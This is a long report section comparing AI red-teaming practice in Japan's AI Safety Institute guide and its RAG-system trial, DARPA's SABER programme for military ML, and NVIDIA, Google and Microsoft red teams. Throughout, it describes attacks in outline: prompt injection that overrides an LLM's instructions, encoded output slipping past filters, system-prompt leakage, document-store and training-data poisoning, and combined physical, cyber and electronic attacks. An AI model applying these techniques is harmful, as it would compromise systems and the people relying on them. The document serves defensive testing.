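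The guide is for companies that develop or provide AI systems, particularly the managers in charge of a system and the executives responsible for AI safety. It covers systems that contain a large language model (LLM), which generates text in response to instructions, including systems that also accept images or speech. The guide describes evasion and poisoning attacks on other ML components, but its detailed procedures are for LLMs. A team testing a car's sign reader would therefore get less from it than from the Sandia paper.

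Prompt injection receives the most attention. In this attack, someone gives an LLM instructions that make it disregard its developer's wishes, either by typing them directly or by hiding them in a document that the LLM will read. The institute wants teams to test the whole system even when a supplier has already tested the LLM well. For example, if other software runs database commands that the LLM writes, a successful injection could damage the database.

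The red team also considers harms an ordinary security test would leave out. Its risk scenarios must cover toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. These categories come from a companion guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024). The institute revised the companion in July 2026 because AI agents, which make decisions and work with outside systems, brought new risks. The red-team guide predates this revision, so a team assessing an agent should also consult the revised companion.

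### Who leads and who attacks

Executives approve and oversee the assessment, and the red team has its own leader. The people who design and carry out the attacks, whom the institute calls attack planners/conductors, need to understand both AI attacks and defences. They may also need help from specialists in conventional security. They have to be ethical, able to communicate with the others involved, and independent of the manager who develops or provides the system.

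Data scientists and domain experts join them on the red team. For a healthcare system, the domain experts might be doctors, pharmacists, nurses or lawyers who know medical law. Such a lawyer could spot a polite, plausible answer that was illegal, where an attack planner might miss it. The institute considers outside experts crucial when the safety requirements or business risks are high, and suggests considering them whenever the company has no suitable staff.

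The system's manager supplies information and a test environment, helps develop the risk scenarios, and later writes the final report and the improvement plan. The company's security, IT and risk-management departments also contribute.

The red team is less independent here than in the journal version of the Sandia paper, where the whole team is independent of the developers. Under the Japanese guide, a manager can influence the budget and scope at the start and the assessment of business risk at the end. One safeguard is that the attack planners write their own report first, and the manager reviews it for factual errors.

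The institute treats the choice between an in-house team and a third party mostly as a matter of staffing. A company can hire outside attack planners if it doesn't have enough of its own, but it then has to trust them with confidential information. The guide doesn't discuss whether outsiders' findings might be more credible, a point Robbins and colleagues raised in 2007.

### Planning and preparation

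The guide divides the work into 15 steps. Most have a counterpart among Sandia's eight:

| Japanese step | Nearest Sandia step |
|---|---|
| **Planning and preparation** | |
| 1. Decide to launch the red team | 1 and 2 |
| 2. Secure the budget, people and any third party | 2 |
| 3. Study the system and plan the work | 1, 3 and 4 |
| 4. Prepare the test environment | No separate step |
| 5. Confirm the escalation flow | None |
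| **Planning and conducting attacks** | |
| 6. Develop risk scenarios | 1 and 5 |
| 7. Develop attack scenarios | 5 |
| 8. Carry out the attacks | 6 |
| 9. Keep records | 6 |
| 10. Close the test | None |
| **Reporting and improvement** | |
| 11. Analyse the results | 7 |
| 12. Write and review the results report | 8 |
| 13. Write the final report | 7 and 8 |
| 14. Plan and make improvements | None beyond recommendations |
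| 15. Follow up | None |

In step 1, the system's manager or the security or IT department writes a proposal covering the purpose, target, schedule, cost and team. Once the executives approve it, the company forms the team, which then makes a detailed plan. This order avoids a difficulty in Sandia's process, where experts help define the scope before the team has any staff.

The detailed plan depends heavily on who made each part of the system. If a company uses a commercial LLM over the internet, the red team can usually test that LLM only as a black box and probably won't know what data it was trained on. Sandia's method relies on the system's owner to release the training data, which a company using a commercial LLM may never have had. With an open-source or in-house LLM, the team may be able to examine the model's parameters and the instructions its developers gave it.

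The institute doesn't collect everything the parties must agree on into one document called rules of engagement, but steps 2 to 5 cover much of what such a document would contain:

- which components the team will test, and how much it will know about them
- whether it will use the live system, a staging copy or a development environment
- which alerts or defences the company will suspend, and whom it will notify
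- how the test will comply with outside suppliers' terms, such as limits on queries
- whether the team has to carry out an attack fully or only show that it may be possible
- how much damage the parties expect, when the team must stop, and how to repair any problem.

A contract with a third party should also cover confidentiality, security measures, a ban on subcontracting and, if necessary, audits. The institute also suggests settling who is liable for problems that arise during the test.

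Testing the live system can slow it down for other users. If the system keeps learning while in use, the parties discuss before the test how far they could restore it. The institute warns that results from a copy may differ from those on the live system.

The escalation flow, which the parties confirm in step 5, determines whom the team contacts when something goes wrong and what happens next. A company can use its existing security incident procedure for this. The guide leaves the criteria for stopping to the parties. For a customer-service chatbot, they might agree to stop testing if customers start to receive other people's personal information.

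The team also has to prepare for a real attack during the exercise, because security staff who have agreed to ignore the alerts might mistake it for the red team's work. The team agrees on a way to report an urgent vulnerability immediately, because a criminal could exploit it before the team finishes its report.

### From a risk to an attack

In step 6, the team starts with the possible harm. It traces how information moves through the system, identifies what needs protection and decides how demanding each safety requirement should be. In the guide's annex, the Japan AI Safety Institute shows who supplies each part of a risk scenario. Attack planners describe the attack, data scientists and the IT and security departments judge its feasibility and technical effects, and the manager, domain experts and risk department consider how it would affect the business. Everyone then considers who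 might attack the system and which users might be harmed.

The Japanese team estimates the business impact before testing and uses that estimate to choose which attacks to try, while Sandia's team completes its worksheet of consequences after testing.

In step 7, the attack planners turn each risk scenario into one or more attack scenarios. For an LLM, they consider three stages: getting past any checks on the input, making the LLM produce a harmful output, and getting that output past any later checks. A system may stop the attack at any of these stages, for example when the next program rejects a dangerous command that the LLM produced.

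The team drops attacks that would cause ethical, legal or social problems but describes the high-risk ones in its report. IDART assessors also keep a record of the attacks they drop.

Step 8 has three rounds. In the first, the team tries many known prompt attacks on the LLM, usually with automated tools. Experts then check the apparent successes by hand because the tools produce many false positives. In the second, they design attacks for this particular system by working backwards from the output that would cause harm. In the third, they try these attacks on the whole system and adjust them based on the results.

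An LLM can respond differently to the same input, so the team has to decide beforehand what counts as success and how many times to try each attack. An attack that works once in 20 attempts, on average, has about a 60 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, so a team that stopped after ten attempts could easily conclude that the system was safe.

During the attacks, the team keeps logs and takes screenshots of successful results, which developers can later use to repeat an attack and check a repair. After testing ends, step 10 requires the company to disable the temporary accounts and restore any defences it relaxed. Otherwise, the system could be less safe than before the assessment.

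### Two reports and a repair plan

The attack planners' results report mainly gives facts, such as what they did, why they consider an attack successful and whether the system's operators noticed it. The manager uses it to write the final report, which assesses the business impact and suggests remedies. The institute requires strict security for the red-team report, but the Sandia paper sets no rules on this.

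In step 14, the manager works out an improvement plan with the departments concerned and submits it to the executives. The plan can include changes to working practices as well as software. The red team dissolves after the executives approve the plan, so in step 15 management has to track the repairs and arrange another test if necessary. The institute also recommends testing again after release when, for example, developers change the LLM's instructions or concept drift occurs.

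### The example: a system that answers from documents

For version 1.10, the institute red-teamed a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an employee asks a question, the application searches a store of internal documents and gives the question and the relevant passages to an LLM, which writes the answer. The Japan AI Safety Institute's final report on the example (2025), a Japanese-language supplement to the guide, lists company know-how and personal information as the assets to protect. The system was already in use and had basic filters, including a list of banned words.

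The testers assumed that the store contained a confidential document that an employee had uploaded by mistake and another document that an attacker had contaminated. The institute explains that it set these conditions so that attacks could succeed. The exercise could therefore show how the system handled such documents, but not how often they would get into the store.

The team table lists 17 people by letter instead of name. Eight belonged to the red team, including five attack planners and two experts. The schedule covers four months.

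The safety requirements reflected how employees used the system. They did security work, so the LLM had to be able to explain some hacking methods, but it was not supposed to provide pornography or information about weapons of mass destruction. This required a high level of control over harmful output. The required level for fairness was low because employees used the system to look up information and its answers did not go directly to customers.

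The team then considered seven risk scenarios. The sample scale gives an attack one to three points for feasibility and one to three for impact. An attack that needs no special knowledge scores three for feasibility, and a direct leak of confidential information scores three for impact. A total of five or six means high risk, three or four means medium, and two means low. The team planned to test the scenarios with at least medium risk.

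| Risk scenario | Risk before testing | Prepared attacks recorded as successful |
|---|---|---|
| R-1: Malicious instructions override the system's intended behaviour | High | 0 |
| R-2: Someone adds false data to the document store | High | 1 |
| R-3: An attacker overloads the system | High | 0 |
| R-4: The system gives harmful answers | Medium to high | 2 |
| R-5: Mismatched access rights let users see restricted documents | Medium to low | Not tested |
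| R-6: An administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake | High | 2 |
| R-7: Garbled or unexpected input makes the answers unstable | Medium | 0 |

The decision to postpone R-5 doesn't quite follow from the scale. The team gave it high impact and low feasibility, which add up to four points, or medium risk. It rated feasibility low because the system did not manage access rights, so an attacker had none to bypass. That makes sense for the system as it stood, but the final report recommends adding access controls, and R-5 would then be worth testing.

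Each risk scenario led to three attack scenarios, one for each stage of getting through the system. The team wrote 70 detailed procedures for the 21 attack scenarios, then set R-5 aside, which left 61 for the test of the whole system. During that test, the team also ran 12 modified procedures and 27 new ones, for a total of 100. The automated round on the LLM used about 10,000 inputs.

Seven procedures succeeded or may have succeeded. Four were in their original form, one was a modified procedure and two were new. The institute notes that the team did not always prove that an attack really worked, because it was looking for possible weaknesses. It grouped the seven results into three vulnerabilities:

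- **Prompt injection, medium risk.** A user could override the developers' instructions to the LLM. Harmful text in an encoded form could also get past the output filter.
- **Poor filtering of confidential documents, medium risk.** The system treated documents marked as confidential like any others, so employees might see material they had no right to read.
- **Possible leakage of the LLM's instructions, low risk.** An attacker who obtained them could use them to design better attacks.

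The single success under R-2 belongs to the second group because it exposed confidential documents rather than spreading false information. The prepared procedures for R-1 had not succeeded, but the two new ones showed that users could override the LLM's instructions and perhaps read them. This supports the institute's advice to keep adapting attacks during a test.

For prompt injection, the report recommends separating the developers' instructions more clearly from what users type. For the second weakness, the company could check documents, including scanned pages, for confidentiality markings at upload and restrict who can read them. The third weakness needed no action in the current system according to the sample scale, but the report still suggests ways to prevent it.

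The ratings also fell between the two stages. Before testing, R-1 had high feasibility and high risk. After the team demonstrated prompt injection, the final report gave the vulnerability low feasibility and medium risk, but it doesn't explain the lower feasibility rating. One possible reason is that only employees could use the system, since the scale counts the need for special access as an obstacle. Another team might have given more weight to the successful attack. In this example, the project team, which included the system's managers, was responsible for the final report.

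The institute published samples of the results report, the final report and a workbook of scenarios and results from steps 6 to 8. The method also produces a proposal, a plan and an improvement plan, but the institute did not publish samples of these. Other companies can therefore copy how the team scored risks, but they have no example of the criteria for stopping a test.

The team did not check whether the system's answers were true, although it had set a high requirement for preventing misinformation because a wrong answer could lead to a security incident at a customer. Sandia's performance assessment would have included this check. According to the report, employees should check the answers themselves.

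## DARPA's red team for military ground and air systems

On 29 January 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had sponsored Sandia's early red team, announced a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). It aims to build a red team for military vehicles and drones that depend on machine learning (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). Researchers had published many attacks on ML models, but according to DARPA's web page *SABER*, nobody had practically demonstrated them in operational settings. The military therefore didn't know how much danger they posed to its own systems.

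### From the laboratory to the field

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invited companies and universities to bid, explains why laboratory results are a poor guide to how well attacks would work on the battlefield. Researchers often start with the model's parameters and complete control over its input. An enemy would have to obtain the parameters or do without them, and then find a way to deliver the attack. In the field, the light and weather change, the vehicle moves, and the sensor processes each picture before the model receives it.

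DARPA treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks could achieve in practice. Wang and colleagues' tests of commercial cars suggest this is usually right, though a few attacks did better on the cars than in the original papers. A field test could therefore show that a feared attack is impractical, or that an attack is more effective than expected.

The US military already had a process for testing cybersecurity in realistic conditions. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's slides for prospective bidders, divides this process into six phases, from understanding the security requirements to a final adversarial assessment. For AI security, Bastian found only rudimentary versions of the first three phases and nothing for the last three. The Department of Defense also had no suitable tools, no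 procedures based on operational experience, no test site and no guidelines for certifying an AI red team.

Since Sandia had already published its eight steps, Bastian's complaint is fairer as a description of practice than of written methods.

### Two nine-month exercises

DARPA planned SABER to last 24 months. The first four months are for preparation and the last two are for writing up the lessons. Two exercises, called SABER-OpX, fill the 18 months in between. Each exercise has four experiments lasting a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months.

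| | SABER-OpX 1 | SABER-OpX 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar (laser ranging) and radar | Optical and thermal |
| System's task | Drive across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the average speed | Reduce the success rate |
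| Location for budgeting | Seattle | West Point, New York |

In the first experiment of each exercise, the red team uses only existing tools and procedures, which gives a baseline. In the other three, it uses what the programme has developed. Bastian wants to test the hypothesis that a red team with the latest techniques can assess these systems more effectively than one without them.

The plan can't fully separate the effect of the new tools from the effect of practice. By the fourth experiment, the red team will have spent three weeks attacking the same type of vehicle, so it would probably do better even with its old tools. A second team that kept the old tools would make the comparison fairer, but the published plan doesn't include one.

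DARPA measures progress with a score called AI red team effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 15 under attack, *P* is 0.75. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to between zero and one. The θ values are weights that add up to one, and DARPA can change them between exercises. An attack scores higher if it is more damaging, faster or cheaper. The targets are 10, 20 and 40 percent above the baseline in the second, third and fourth experiments.

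A team could reach these targets in very different ways. Suppose *P* has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost have weights of 0.25 each. If the baseline attack has a *P* of 0.9 and a *T* and *C* of 0.6, it scores about 1.33. The team could raise the score by 40 percent with an attack that has the same *T* and *C* but cuts *P* to about 0.47, which would roughly halve the vehicle's speed. It could also reduce both *T* and *C* to about 0.17 and leave *P* at 0.9, in which case the vehicle would be no slower than in the first experiment.

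DARPA designed the score to reveal such trade-offs, and a cheaper attack is a concern because more opponents could afford it. Still, a military commander would need the three values separately to know how much damage to expect. For the drones, a chart in Bastian's slides gives the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Using that rate in the formula would be a mistake because better attacks would lower the score. The definition in the solicitation doesn't have this problem.

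### Who supplies, attacks and evaluates

DARPA divides the participants into three technical teams (TTs), and splits the first in two:

| Team | Who is on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| TT1.1 | Several contractors | Supplies attack techniques and tools |
| TT1.2 | One contractor | Combines them into a single toolkit |
| TT2, the blue teams | Groups already developing military systems with AI | Provides the vehicles and drones and supports the experiments |
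| TT3 | A government team, which may include national laboratories, research centres and government specialists | Plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects |

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a set of answers to bidders, explains that TT1 and TT3 together form the red team and share everything they make. The contractors attend the experiments and help adjust their tools on site, while the government team uses them.

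DARPA planned to assemble the red team itself from the best proposals in each skill area, so bidders didn't have to cover every skill and got no extra credit for doing so. This makes it easier for small specialist firms to take part, but people from different companies then have to learn to work together in a few months. The four months of preparation and the baseline experiment give them some time for this.

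The red team is separate from the people who developed the vehicles and drones, as the journal version of the Sandia paper requires. But the government team that carries out the attacks also evaluates those attacks, and DARPA notes that ARTE measures this team's performance more directly than the contractors'. A vehicle's speed is hard to dispute, but it takes more judgement to decide how to scale time and cost, or whether a drone failed because of the attack or the wind. DARPA left the decision about scaling until after the baseline experiment. An outside evaluator could check such judgements.

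### Combining four kinds of attack

SABER's threat model combines four means of attack, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE:

- **Physical** means change something in the surroundings that the sensors observe.
- **Adversarial AI** exploits the way a model learns or makes decisions.
- **Cyber** means give the attacker a way into computers, networks or stored data.
- **Electronic warfare** uses electromagnetic energy, such as radio signals, to interfere with sensors or communications.

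Other researchers had studied each of these separately. Bastian said in DARPA's press announcement for the programme, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), that the unexplored question was "how an adversary can combine these things to cause real harm". An attacker may need one kind of skill to reach the system and another to make the model fail. DARPA calls this sequence an AI kill chain and expects the red team to carry out both parts.

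The combination also lets the team assess more than the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the environment, sensors, data links and development process. Smith and colleagues had made a similar case but left the full cyber assessment to others. SABER puts cyber specialists on the same red team, although it limits what they may try to achieve.

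The red team may use cyber or electronic means to make an AI component fail, but not to take over the vehicle's steering directly. Cyberattacks on the blue team's command posts are also out of scope. These limits keep the exercises focused on weaknesses that AI introduces. A low ARTE score therefore wouldn't prove that a vehicle is secure, because a real enemy could choose an easier attack that doesn't target the AI.

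The red team receives no passwords, model parameters or planted backdoors before an exercise, but DARPA plans to vary how much the team knows, using white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. DARPA doesn't define "hidden-box", which presumably means that the team can't even query the model. Comparing these levels could be one of the most useful parts of the programme. If attacks worked nearly as well with little information as with a lot, the military would learn that keeping a model's design secret does little to protect it.

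Sandia's 2023 method relies on information from the system's owner, but the SABER team has to find out whether an opponent without that information could exploit weaknesses. DARPA describes that opponent mainly by its means and access, whereas Sandia's older adversary models also included motivation and tolerance for risk.

A team with this threat model needs more than ML and cyber expertise. DARPA asked for specialists in manufacturing and printing, light projection and electronic warfare, and encouraged bidders to find partners in physical security, computer vision and robotics. It also told bidders that experience red-teaming language models would be somewhat relevant. Each specialist's choices affect the others' work. For example, someone who designs a pattern on a screen has to know how accurately a printer can reproduce its colours and the distance from which a moving vehicle's camera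 will view it.

TT1.2's toolkit is supposed to help the government team combine these skills. Bastian eventually wants an autonomous software agent that takes a description of a system and recommends which techniques to use on it. A later red team might then need fewer specialists for planning but would still need people to operate the equipment.

### The conditions for taking part

DARPA's answers to about 100 questions from bidders give the clearest picture of the practical rules. The red team works on site during the experiments. When a bidder asked about using a distributed or crowdsourced team, with only some members on site, DARPA replied that the on-site work would make this difficult. It wanted the relevant staff to attend all seven days of each event. Between events, contractors work at their own facilities.

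Everyone at the exercises needs a SECRET security clearance or higher. The lead organisation on each contract must be American, be able to store and process secret information, and have at least three key managers who are US citizens with that clearance. People without clearance may do some unclassified research. Foreign students may take part only if they are "US persons", a category that includes permanent residents. The university must keep non-citizens away from classified work. Techniques classified above SECRET are out of scope.

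These rules protect information about weaknesses in military systems, but they exclude many people who study attacks on ML. Contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything about the work, so outside researchers may have little chance to check the results.

SABER covers discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by recognising an object in a picture. It excludes large language models and other foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks). DARPA chose discriminative models because it expected them to be widespread in military systems soon. Bastian also told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming generative AI but paid less attention to older kinds of ML on the battlefield. The Japanese guide complements SABER because its detailed procedures are for language models.

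The blue teams don't have to cooperate with every test. For example, DARPA doesn't guarantee that a blue team will retrain its model on data the red team has tampered with. This is realistic, because an actual attacker couldn't count on retraining either, but an attack that fails for this reason reveals little about how the model would have responded. DARPA also expects the red team to deal with several sensors at once and to experiment with how easily the defenders can notice an attack. It doesn't limit the red team's computing power but takes it into account when measuring an attack's effectiveness.

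The red team shares its findings with the blue teams, who can then decide what to repair, but the programme does not include making the systems more robust. Under the Sandia and Japanese methods, the red team or the system's manager also proposes remedies.

The tools may also have an offensive use. DARPA said that attacks on an adversary's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope" when asked about them. It also listed US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace, among the organisations that might take over the programme's results. Sandia defines red teaming as defensive. The SABER exercises fit that definition because they test American systems with the blue teams' participation, but using the same toolkit against an enemy's drones would fall outside it.

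DARPA's answers are conditions for a contract and don't amount to rules of engagement. For instance, they don't specify who may stop a moving vehicle during a test or how the blue team would restore a model after the red team tampered with it.

### Contracts but no published results

The programme started later than DARPA had planned. In March 2025, the agency expected to begin in early November. It later extended the deadline for proposals from 6 May to 3 June, the date given in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems*. The first known contracts date from 1 February 2026.

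BAE Systems received one of two SABER awards, worth $3,888,370, according to DARPA's award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin received the other, worth $4,699,075, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In March, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) noted that more awards might follow. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, with Scientific Systems Company as a partner.

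The three contracts total about $12.6 million. Kitware is developing physical attack techniques and will take part in field tests, which matches the work of TT1.1. The public notices don't show which of these companies, if any, is responsible for the toolkit.

DARPA hasn't publicly confirmed which ground vehicle the red team will attack, either. One bidder assumed it would come from RACER, a DARPA programme for autonomous off-road driving, and DARPA's answer neither confirmed nor corrected the assumption. RACER completed its final tests by January 2026, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*, so its software would at least have been ready in time.

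No results or report of a completed SABER exercise appear to have been public by early December 2026. If the 24 months began with the February contracts, the first exercise would have started in June, and three of its four experiments would have been due by the end of November. The exercises are classified and DARPA controls publication, so the lack of news doesn't show that the programme is behind schedule. On the same assumption, the second exercise would end in November 2027. SABER is aimed at systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, so some may be in service before the red team finishes.

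## Company red teams at NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft

NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft each have a permanent red team that tests the company's own AI systems. These teams move from one product to the next and can reuse what they learn, whereas a red team under the Japanese guide dissolves when its assessment is over. The companies have described the work in blog posts, reports and a research paper, but they choose what to disclose. Only Google's account covers rules of engagement in any detail.

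### NVIDIA: one diagram for the whole assessment

NVIDIA introduced its team in a 2023 blog post, *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*. The members are data scientists and offensive security professionals, who attack systems with permission. The team works within the company's information security programme to identify risks and help reduce them.

The team guides its assessments with a framework that puts four subjects in one diagram. Governance, risk and compliance is at the top and covers company-wide security requirements. The ML development process is at the bottom. The diagram also shows methodology, meaning the kinds of testing the team can do, and technology, from development tools to the company's network and the internet.

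Under governance, the team looks for technical, reputational and compliance risks. A technical risk is that someone compromises the system through a flaw. A reputational risk is that the model's behaviour reflects badly on the company, and a compliance risk is that the system breaks a rule and the company is fined. One flaw can create all three. For example, if an intruder steals medical records from a model's training data, the company may also lose its customers' trust and have to notify the patients.

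The development process has eight phases: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end of life. The last phase is easy to overlook. A company may stop using a model but leave a copy on a server, and that copy still contains whatever the model learned from private data.

The methodology divides the testing into four parts, and NVIDIA suggests who is likely to have the skills for each:

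| Part | What the team looks for | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information about the system and ways to reach it | Offensive security staff |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Ordinary flaws in software and infrastructure | Offensive security staff |
| Model vulnerabilities | Evasion, poisoning, and leaks of the model or its training data | ML researchers |
| Harm and abuse | Harmful uses, bias, and models that don't reflect the place of use | Responsible AI staff |

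NVIDIA prefers to keep the people who handle each part on the same team or on neighbouring ones, because they learn from each other. NVIDIA's security staff have contributed to academic papers, and its data scientists have received credit for finding software vulnerabilities. A company could also give each part to a different department.

Before an assessment, the team uses the diagram to show the people responsible for a system which risks the company wants to eliminate, what testing the team will do and which systems the work could affect. For example, if developers were still collecting pictures for a road-sign reader, the team could mark the data-collection phase and the servers that store the pictures, so everyone would know that the car was out of scope. NVIDIA also uses the boundaries to keep the team focused on ML systems.

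Staff can use the same diagram for discussions that involve no testing. In one of NVIDIA's sample scenarios, developers have trained several models on a dataset that turns out to contain personal information, and a customer is asking about it. The participants must work out which models are affected, who is responsible for them and whether those people would notice a change.

NVIDIA says its methodology "does not prescribe behaviors or processes" and only organises them, so it can't replace rules of engagement. Two managers could agree that a training server is in scope and still disagree about whether the team may change the data on it.

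The team assesses AI applications before they go into production, and it has published its most common findings so that other developers can look for the same faults. In *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2025), NVIDIA describes three serious weaknesses from assessments of dozens of applications:

- The application runs code that an LLM wrote without isolating it from the rest of the system.
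- A document store that supplies an LLM with information has the wrong access permissions, so users can read files they shouldn't see or add misleading ones.
- The application displays links or images from the LLM's answers in a way that could send private data to an outsider.

NVIDIA recommends remedies for each weakness. For the first, developers can restrict the LLM to a fixed list of functions or run its code in an isolated environment. The Japanese trial also found a document store without suitable access controls, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to one company. Developers could fix all three weaknesses without retraining a model, and a team that tested only the model would probably have missed them. NVIDIA doesn't report how often each weakness appeared or how many applications the developers repaired.

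### Google: two red teams and a set of rules

Google has had a red team for more than a decade and later added an AI Red Team. As Fabian and Rosenblatt explain in *How Google Does It* (2026), the AI team has specialists who can carry out complex attacks on AI systems. Daniel Fabian, who directs Google's red teams, says they also draw on the company's reports about real attackers, research from its Google DeepMind AI laboratory, and colleagues who test for abusive content.

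The team begins an exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. It then works out what the attacker would target and which steps they would need. It checks recent research to separate practical attacks from those that are still theoretical. The team therefore derives the scope from the threat model, which is the reverse of the Sandia process.

In *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) want Google's product engineers to do enough adversarial testing themselves that the company's AI red team can concentrate on attacks that involve several systems. Adversarial testing can examine one part of a system, for example by looking for prompts that produce unwanted answers, while a red team plays an attacker with a particular goal from beginning to end.

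Some of those attacks require access that outsiders don't have. To tamper with training data, an attacker might first have to compromise an internal system, then move through the network to the data pipeline. Google's two red teams may work together in such cases. The traditional team can break in and get the AI team into position to attack the model or its data. Fabian and Rosenblatt reason that real attackers don't care about the boundaries between departments and will use whichever route is easiest.

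A joint exercise tests whether an intruder could reach the pipeline at all, which ML specialists might otherwise have to assume. If the traditional team fails to get in, however, the ML specialists have nothing to attack unless somebody gives them access. If they are given access, the company would learn both that its outer defences held this time and what an intruder could have done behind them.

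Fabian and Rosenblatt describe few limits on what the teams may target but strict rules on how they behave:

- They may attack only systems, services and devices that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages.
- They may not coerce, bribe or threaten anyone.
- They may not touch real customer data, even if they find a flaw that would let them.
- They must keep a detailed log of everything that happens during the exercise.

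To make exercises realistic without using customers' data, the teams create synthetic accounts that they are allowed to attack. Google's red team keeps a log of its actions, which protects its members by letting them show afterwards exactly what they did. The log also helps Google's defenders distinguish the exercise from a real attack, and after the exercise the two sides compare it with what the defenders noticed.

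These rules prevent the teams from carrying out some realistic attacks in full. Fabian and Crisp warn that an attacker could place misleading text on public websites and wait for a developer to collect it as training data. Since Google doesn't own most of those websites, its red team would have to imitate the attack with made-up pages. The team can't bribe an employee either, but it could ask one to play a corrupt insider, as Sandia's team did in an exercise in 2000. Fabian and Rosenblatt don't cover who may halt an exercise or how to restore a model after a poisoning test.

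The team records its results as attack narratives and shares them with the people concerned. Google uses the results to improve its products, direct research and decide where to spend money on security. The exercises also give defenders practice responding to attacks. Fabian and Crisp acknowledge that some attacks have no simple fix, and they recommend retesting systems with new techniques.

### Microsoft's review of 100 products

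Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks on older kinds of ML. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reviews the team's later work on generative AI. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* lists the mix as 45 percent apps and features, 24 percent models, 16 percent plugins and 15 percent copilots (Microsoft's name for AI assistants), so about three-quarters were systems built around a model.

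In the review, Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from experience rather than from an experiment, and illustrate them with five case studies they selected. They don't report how many operations found a serious flaw, how long an operation took or how many people it needed.

They describe every test with the same five parts, which they call a threat model ontology. One case study, about gender bias in an image generator, fits it like this:

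| Part | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | A text-to-image generator |
| Actor | The person whom the team imitates | An ordinary user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages, methods and exact steps of the test | Ask for pictures of people, such as a secretary and a boss, without giving their gender |
| Weakness | The fault that makes the result possible | Bias in the model |
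| Impact | The harm that could follow | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes |

The team sent each request 50 times, because a single picture couldn't reveal a pattern, and labelled the genders of the people in the pictures by hand. The test assumes a user with no hostile intent, so it falls outside Sandia's definition of red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues include ordinary users because a system can also fail by accident. They argue that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to get it.

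The team sets the scope by starting with the possible impact and working backwards to the ways of causing it, much as IDART assessors start with the outcome an owner fears most. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it. An LLM that helps novelists could cause far more harm if a hospital used it to summarise patient records. A small model with only basic knowledge of chemistry may not need testing for whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon.

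Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple attacks and attacks on whole systems before mathematical ones, because they found that basic methods often worked as well or better. This agrees with the case studies that Apruzzese and colleagues collected, though a team that tries simple attacks first will find more that work. Old security problems also still matter. In one case study, a video-processing application used an outdated component that could have given an attacker access to internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

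Another lesson is that red teaming differs from running a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions. A benchmark makes models easy to compare, but it measures only harms its designers had in mind. Microsoft's team also explores unfamiliar harms. In one operation, it connected an LLM to speech software to see whether the combination could run a convincing voice scam. Findings from such work can go into later benchmarks.

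Harmful content is also harder to judge than a typical software flaw, partly because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful. The team has therefore relied on specialists to assess answers about subjects such as medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that LLMs were good enough to judge simple cases, such as explicit sexual content, but less reliable in these fields. Models have improved considerably since then.

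The team tested one family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and wants people from more cultures to help design such tests. It also worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. Sandia's process calls for a narrower range of specialists.

Bullwinkel and colleagues set out no rules of engagement, but they do address the welfare of testers, who may have to read a great deal of disturbing material. They recommend mental health support and procedures that let testers step away from the work. In 2023, Microsoft committed to independent red teaming of all its high-risk AI systems before deployment.

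The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams receive the resources to fix them, so the testers don't have to judge their own repairs. Microsoft may repeat the cycle of testing and repair, since a repair can introduce a new problem. It did so over several rounds while making its Phi-3 language models safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the work ever to be complete. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

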